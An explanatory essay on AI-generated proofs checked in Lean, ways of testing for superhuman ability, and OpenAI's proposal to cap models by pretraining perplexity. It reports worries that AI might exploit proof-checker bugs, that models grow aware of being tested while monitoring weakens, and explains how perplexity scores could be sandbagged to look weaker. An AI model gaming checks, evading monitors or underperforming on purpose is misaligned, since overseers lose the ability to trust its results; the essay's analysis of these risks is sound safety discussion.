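OpenAI's October proof was only 13 pages long and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the methods in its autumn papers, it gave no actual algorithm. The computer scientist Rafael Pass soon built one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, starts from a trick for multiplying one polynomial $A$ by many others, $P_1,\dots,P_{c+1}$. Instead of multiplying $A$ by each of them, Pass multiplies it by the $c$ combinations $P_j-zP_{j+1}$, shifts the results and adds them. Nearly everything cancels:

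$$\sum_{j=1}^{c}z^{j-1}A\,(P_j-zP_{j+1})=AP_1-z^{c}AP_{c+1}.$$

The factor $z^c$ moves the second product clear of the first, so one can read off $AP_1$ and then work out the other products in turn. So far there is no gain, because the combined polynomials are slightly longer than the originals, which uses up the saving. But the two surviving products have a gap between them, and the middle part of one more product fits into it. That makes $c+2$ results from $c$ multiplications. Repeating the trick in many variables, and converting it into a rule for matrices, gives exponents as close as one likes to

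$$\frac32\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

With $c=10$ this is about 2.367, already just below the old record. As $c$ grows, the fraction approaches $\frac32$ and the exponent approaches $\frac32\times\frac32=\frac94$.

This left open whether a cleverer method could do better. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that these particular ingredients can't do better, but the result doesn't apply to other methods. Proving that no method can beat a given exponent is much harder. Earlier lower bounds were only multiples of $n^2$, such as $2.5n^2$, which don't rule out an exponent of 2.

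On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly $9/4$. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument, which is by contradiction. If there were a faster way to multiply matrices, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But another part of the proof shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no faster method can exist.

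*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) calculates the number from a geometric picture in which the effort of sharing information between two places is the distance between them. Three arms of length 1 meet at a point, so the three distances from tip to tip add up to 6. Sharing one bit among all three tips takes an effort of $8/3$, and $6\div\frac83=\frac94$.

People had worked on $\omega$ for 57 years. The October result improved on their record, and after the November result nobody can improve on $9/4$, which makes the exponent optimal in Arbital's terms.

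### What Lean checks

OpenAI also wrote the November proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however strange the proof is.

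A reader still has to make sure that it's the right theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement all the same, though it would reject any attempted proof. Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code:

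- whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper;
- whether the code compiles;
- whether it proves that statement and not a subtly altered one;
- whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

Buzzard found that, for about 38 of 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not said that the code for these theorems did.

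The statement for $\omega$ is short and readable. It counts additions, subtractions and multiplications, requires the program to give the exact product, and defines the exponent as the lowest achievable growth rate. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the code behind it runs to 257,771 lines. The auditors rebuilt all of it on 5 December, and two independent checkers accepted it.

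Unlike the paper, the Lean version doesn't allow division. This makes little difference, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The Lean version also omits the paper's result that, for matrices of a fixed size, any method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions.

### Riemann and Poincaré

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. The function encodes where the prime numbers fall, so the hypothesis, if true, would mean that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $\sqrt{x}$. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker limit of about $x^{7/8}$. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes this result as unprecedented. For primes up to $10^{24}$, the proven limit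 is about $10^{21}$, compared with about $10^{12}$ under Riemann's hypothesis.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof made with the company's model Claude, without an accompanying paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Volunteers counted about 17 million lines of Lean, none of them comments.

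The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that all four of Buzzard's questions had satisfactory answers. One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Its creator, Breitner, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof.

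The proof is therefore correct, but nobody can yet explain it from beginning to end, including Alpöge.

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Two spaces match *continuously* if one can pair up their points without tearing, and *smoothly* if the pairing also has no creases. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different problem.

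### What beating a whole field shows

In these cases, AI is measured against everyone who ever worked on the problem, with all the methods they left behind, which is a far stronger opponent than an exam candidate. The results came much sooner than well-informed people expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

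A test made up of open problems is unfair to people in one respect, because it leaves out everything they have solved. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems, people have solved 900, and a machine has a 50% chance of solving any given problem, however hard people find it. The machine solves about 50 of the remaining 100, which looks superhuman, but without access to people's solutions it would also have failed at about 450 of the problems they solved. Success at open problems shows that a machine can do something the field had not done, but other evidence is needed to show that it is better at mathematics overall.

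One such test uses problems that people have solved but not published. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten such research questions, and kept their own answers secret for a short time. OpenAI submitted solutions and said that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. If those people could recognise a correct proof, the success was partly due to them.

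Failures need to be reported as well, because a count of successes alone doesn't show whether a machine solves half of the open problems it is given or one in a thousand. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI set its model about 4,000 open problems for the October release and announced results on 372, or 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of the list. That rate is remarkably high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, especially since each result took on average only about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. OpenAI's earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%, so the figure depends heavily on which problems are on the list.

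These limits affect what one can predict about the next problem, but they don't weaken the individual proofs. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be correct if a thousand other attempts had failed.

### The human share

The amount of human help varies widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August, gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for the text the model needed to find all the solutions. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. For the Navier–Stokes result in September, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's (2026) digest of reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

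| Result, 2026 | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | Found the arguments and put them into Lean | Prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Searched with 10,000 agents | Directed the agents |
| 372 problems, October | Solved most of them from a single prompt | Supplied the list of problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Supplied the decisive idea | Guided the search for weeks |
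| Elliptic curves, August to November | Helped to search for record curves | Invented the technique in 2006 |

Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis was the closest to a partnership. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude then made the crucial suggestion. Nobody ran Claude without Alpöge, so we can't tell whether it would have found the proof alone. The result shows that a person and a machine together can do what people alone had not managed in 167 years, but it doesn't show that the person no longer had anything to contribute.

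Work on elliptic curves shows more clearly how much people contributed. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$. Given a few solutions whose coordinates are fractions, one can build others, for instance by drawing a line through two of them and finding where it meets the curve again. The curve's *rank* is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to build all the other such solutions. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

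The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The machines extended his idea, which is an achievement but a different one from having the idea. They did not answer the deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit. If ranks can, the record is a test with no maximum score. It is also fairly easy to mark, since a computer can check that 32 listed solutions are independent.

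People also contribute by recognising which results matter. While working towards $\omega=9/4$, OpenAI's model proved a limit on how small a computer circuit can be if it checks whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this answered a question open since the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed out its importance after publication. A test that counted only finished proofs would give people no credit for recognising that importance.

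One attempt made without AI did less well. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician at Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours.

### Testing for superintelligence beyond mathematics

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. For an old open problem, the human side of the comparison already exists, because people have tried to solve it, but they have probably done far less work than the definition requires. If fifty people had worked full-time on matrix multiplication since 1969, they would have done $50\times57=2{,}850$ person-years of work, while 10,000 experts would do 100,000 in a decade. A machine that solves such a problem has therefore outperformed the mathematicians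 who actually worked on it, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the group in the definition.

The definition by Genewein and colleagues also requires a system to outperform human groups across a very wide range of tasks, so a tester would need open problems from biology, engineering, economics and many other fields. A system that succeeded only on problems whose answers Lean can check would not qualify.

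At the far end of their scale is a theoretical ideal they call Universal AI. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed a matching measure of intelligence in 2007 that involves no people at all. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is how well the agent is expected to do in an environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments count for more, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. A human could have a score on this scale, but nothing special happens there. Unfortunately no program can calculate $K$ in general, so anyone who wants an actual number has to choose a sample of environments, and the choice of tasks affects the result here as it does in every other test.

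Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more concrete test. Developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1915, when Einstein completed his general theory of relativity, and see whether it could find the theory. This avoids the bias of open problems, because people have solved this one but the model wouldn't have seen the solution. Testers would also know what to look for. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so any theory replacing Newton's would have to account for the difference.

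The result would depend on the cut-off date. Training texts up to 1911 would include special relativity, from 1905, and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed room, while texts up to 1904 would include neither. There is also far less text from before 1911 than today's models are trained on, so a model might fail only because it had too little training text. Later knowledge could also leak in through a modern introduction to an old book or a mislabelled date.

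A hint could spoil the test more easily than a leak could. Asking the model for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity tells it which question to work on, and choosing that question was part of what Einstein did. A stricter test would give the model the physics of the time and ask only what was wrong with it.

One success would show that a machine could match one great scientist once. Repeating the test with many cut-off dates and fields would be more informative, because testers could count how many later discoveries the machine makes and how soon. The machine could also make discoveries that people haven't reached yet, and testers would then have no known answer to compare them with.

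### Judging work that nobody can follow

If an AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean that was too long for anyone to read, Lean could still check it. No such checker exists for a new economic policy or a theory of consciousness. If a machine's work in these areas were far better than ours, we might not be able to tell it from confident-sounding nonsense.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Matrix multiplication is itself an example. Suppose a machine says that the product of $A$ and $B$ is $C$. Instead of repeating the calculation, one can pick a random list of zeros and ones, $r$, and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes only about $n^2$ steps. If $C$ is wrong, each try reveals it at least half the time, so twenty tries miss the error with a probability of at most

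$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}\approx\text{one in a million}.$$

Since $\omega$ is $9/4$ and not 2, checking a large enough product this way takes fewer steps than any possible method of computing it. A person could likewise test a machine's design for a bridge or a battery without following how the machine arrived at it.

Experiments allow similar checks in science. A drug trial can show that a medicine works when no one understands why, and a physicist can test a theory's predictions without understanding how anyone thought of it. But some results take too long to arrive. If a machine recommends a policy whose benefits should appear in thirty years, people have to decide whether to adopt it long before they can see the result. Experiments also detect only the effects that someone thought to measure.

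Checking a sample works when one error doesn't affect the rest of the work, as in a large batch of translations. If 5% of the sentences are wrong, a reader who checks 100 at random will almost certainly find some of the errors. In a long chain of reasoning, a single error can invalidate the whole argument. If one step in a chain of 1,000 is wrong, a reader who checks 100 at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October papers, none of which included Lean code, because of a sign error.

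Another possibility is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The hope is that a person who could never find a flaw in a long argument could still recognise it once an opponent had narrowed the dispute to a single step. The objections to Masullo's draft are encouraging because the AI models pointed to specific places that a mathematician could examine. It's less clear that this works when the disputed step is a matter of judgement, and METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two systems with similar training might also make the same mistake, so neither would point it out.

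Testers can measure how good such critics are by hiding known errors in otherwise sound work, then counting how many a critic finds and how often it objects to work that has no errors. If a critic finds 90 of 100 planted errors and rarely raises false alarms, then its failure to find an error in a new argument is some evidence that the argument is sound. But people have to plant the errors, so the test covers only mistakes that people can think of, and a machine well beyond human ability may make other kinds.

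## Perplexity: a measure that needs no human opponent

It is hard to mark work beyond human ability when nobody knows the right answers. Predicting text avoids this problem because the right answer is the next word of the document, which a tester can look up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict text and agree on limits based partly on the result. Language models already predicted text better than people in 2022, so the measure can show how much models have improved since then but not where human level is.

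### From predictions to a score

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token from the ones before it. It does this by giving every possible token a probability. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the tester gives the model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to the next word in the sentence, "chocolate".

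If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, its *loss* over $N$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its *perplexity* is $e^{L}$. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

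People often use "perplexity" loosely for both numbers. The figures OpenAI published are losses, and the table converts them.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next big change | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

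Loss also measures compression. The better a model predicts a file, the less information one has to store to reconstruct the file with the model's help. Storage requires $L/\ln 2$ bits per token, so a million tokens of computer code would take about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and 137 at a loss of 0.76, not counting the model itself.

Predicting text counts as behaviour, because the tester scores only the model's output. OpenAI tests models on code from its private codebase that it has kept out of training, so that they can't recite text they have memorised. But the score is for the model at the end of pretraining, a form that nobody outside the company uses.

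### Why better prediction suggests general ability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. This is plausible because almost any knowledge helps to predict some text. For example, doing a sum helps to predict the number after the equals sign, and working out what a program is for helps to predict its next line.

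Most tokens need no such effort, which is why small changes in the average can matter. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a particular skill, and that a model that acquires this skill raises its probability for those tokens from 5% to 95%. Its loss falls by

$$0.01\times\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx0.03.$$

A model that had only become slightly better at guessing punctuation could show the same fall. Researchers can't tell from the loss alone which of these happened, or forecast what a model will be able to do. After OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

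### People had already lost by 2022

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people and models directly in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). In their first experiment, 60 people saw the beginning of a web page and guessed the next token. The software then revealed the right answer and asked for the token after that, so players had some chance to improve. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, was right 49% of the time on the same material.

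That experiment counted only whether the first guess was right. Perplexity requires probabilities, and no person can assign a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens. The researchers therefore showed people two candidates, the real next token and one a language model had proposed, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They estimated human perplexity from the answers. In both experiments, people did worse than even fairly small language models.

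These models were superhuman at a stated task, yet hardly anyone took this to mean that superhuman intelligence had arrived. One reason is that people don't practise the task. We read to find out what a text means, and have little reason to learn where a program splits words. Pretraining rewards a model for learning millions of facts that a skilled writer may not know, such as how often American news sites put a comma after "Monday".

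The average also gives little weight to the predictions that need understanding. As an invented example, suppose these make up a tenth of all tokens. People get 60% of them right and 26% of the routine ones. A model gets 20% and 52%. Their overall scores are

$$0.1\times60+0.9\times26\approx29\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1\times20+0.9\times52\approx49\%,$$

the same as in the experiment. The people are three times as good at the hard tokens and still lose easily. Nobody has shown that the real results break down this way, but the totals can't rule it out.

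Most importantly, GPT-3 was visibly incompetent at much ordinary work. People judged it by the tasks they cared about, and an excellent score on an unfamiliar game did not change their minds. That seems to have been the right response, because winning that game is weak evidence of general ability, although continued improvement at it has coincided with much progress elsewhere.

### Pachocki's proposal

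According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the perplexity of its models privately since at least 2019. Pachocki published the figures since GPT-3.5 in an essay on 22 November. He acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

The essay links falls in loss to new abilities, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* as fluent conversation first, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. That range includes $\ln 2\approx0.693$, where perplexity is exactly 2 and the model is on average as unsure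 as someone calling a coin toss. Nothing special should happen at that point, since its position depends on how the software splits text into tokens.

Models may soon reach a loss of 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, instead of the nearly three years it would have taken at the older rate.

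Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI's test text is code, and recent models train on more code than older ones, so they might have improved more on code than on other text. OpenAI also admits that it has little text that was kept out of training. These are reasonable doubts about the factor of seven, though according to Don't Worry About the Vase the acceleration is probably real.

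Pachocki proposes that companies agree on *common limits*, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full. In it, Pachocki also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. The case for a limit therefore rests on abilities growing while the means of inspecting them weaken. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

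### Gains that the loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later.

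Models with almost the same loss can therefore differ greatly. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher scores are better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

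The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below o1 and o3, which are reasoning models. Scores also varied among three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, which scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Lower loss still seems to help when other things are similar, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and neither was a reasoning model.

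OpenAI's curve also shows little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It doesn't reflect the large gains on other tests between 2023 and late 2025, when o3 did far better than earlier models on Chollet's puzzles and METR's time horizon grew many times over. These gains are hard to reconcile with Pachocki's claim that new abilities emerge mainly through better compression, unless one sees reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities that models had already acquired in pretraining.

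Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. The study used 19 reasoning models whose developers had published the trained networks, with release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted for differences in tokens. A simple formula then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index that combines results from many benchmarks:

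$$\text{score}=a-bL+ct.$$

Here $t$ is the release date, so $c$ is how fast scores rise when loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, and

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3}\approx52\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The formula fitted well, and it made little difference whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages, which weakens Ord's objection somewhat.

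If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that they would. The estimate also comes from a period when companies could improve pretraining freely. Under a cap, they would presumably move people and computing power into reinforcement learning, and scores at a fixed loss would then rise faster than 6.9 points a year. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path", so a cap meant to improve safety could reduce it.

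### One number, different units

The losses that companies now report also can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Some companies' code may be more repetitive than others'. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's software also splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's does, which lowers the loss per token.

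Suppose two models are equally good and give a whole passage the same probability, for a total loss of 130. If one company's software cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 180, the losses per token are

$$\frac{130}{130}=1.00\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{130}{180}\approx0.72.$$

On OpenAI's scale, the first figure corresponds to a 2022 chatbot and the second to a model better than the ones that began solving open problems. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy, and OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to do. Testing models on the same text is harder, because if a company shares its private code, others could train on it.

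A company near a limit would want its model to look weak, whereas companies usually want their models to look strong on benchmarks. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Halving the probability of the right token in a tenth of cases would be subtler and just as effective. It adds $0.1\times\ln2\approx0.07$ to the loss, enough to make a model at 0.69 look like one at 0.76.

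In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman likewise thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of texts would be trivial, but thought pretraining perplexity was still harder to game than most alternatives. Both can be right, because a company acting in good faith has no reason to sabotage its score. The measure can work as a limit only if someone outside the company can check it, and Kaplan suggested in a reply that evaluators be placed inside the companies. Kaplan would also combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

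### A limit without a human level

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman gave no numbers for the limits, but suggested using Pachocki's measure.

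Perplexity does not fit the wording of the proposal, because measuring how far a machine exceeds people requires knowing where people fall on the scale. Nobody seems to have tested people on OpenAI's private code, but people have lost to models older and weaker than GPT-3.5 on web pages, so they would very probably score worse than 0.99. Every point on OpenAI's published curve would then be beyond human level, including models that couldn't do most office jobs. The competition threshold would lie before the curve begins, and nothing about the curve suggests that crossing it mattered.

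Even with a human score, distances on the scale would be hard to interpret. Nobody can predict some of what programmers write, such as variable names, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but its value is unknown. If the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.3, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.6, the fall removed almost three fifths, and much less improvement is still possible.

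Companies could still agree on a limit without a meaningful human score for comparison. A common limit of 0.70 could slow the development of models that predict better than today's, if the companies measured it in the same way and also dealt with reinforcement learning. This would limit how far new models go beyond existing ones, but limiting how far they go beyond people would require a different test, one that allows a meaningful comparison with human performance.
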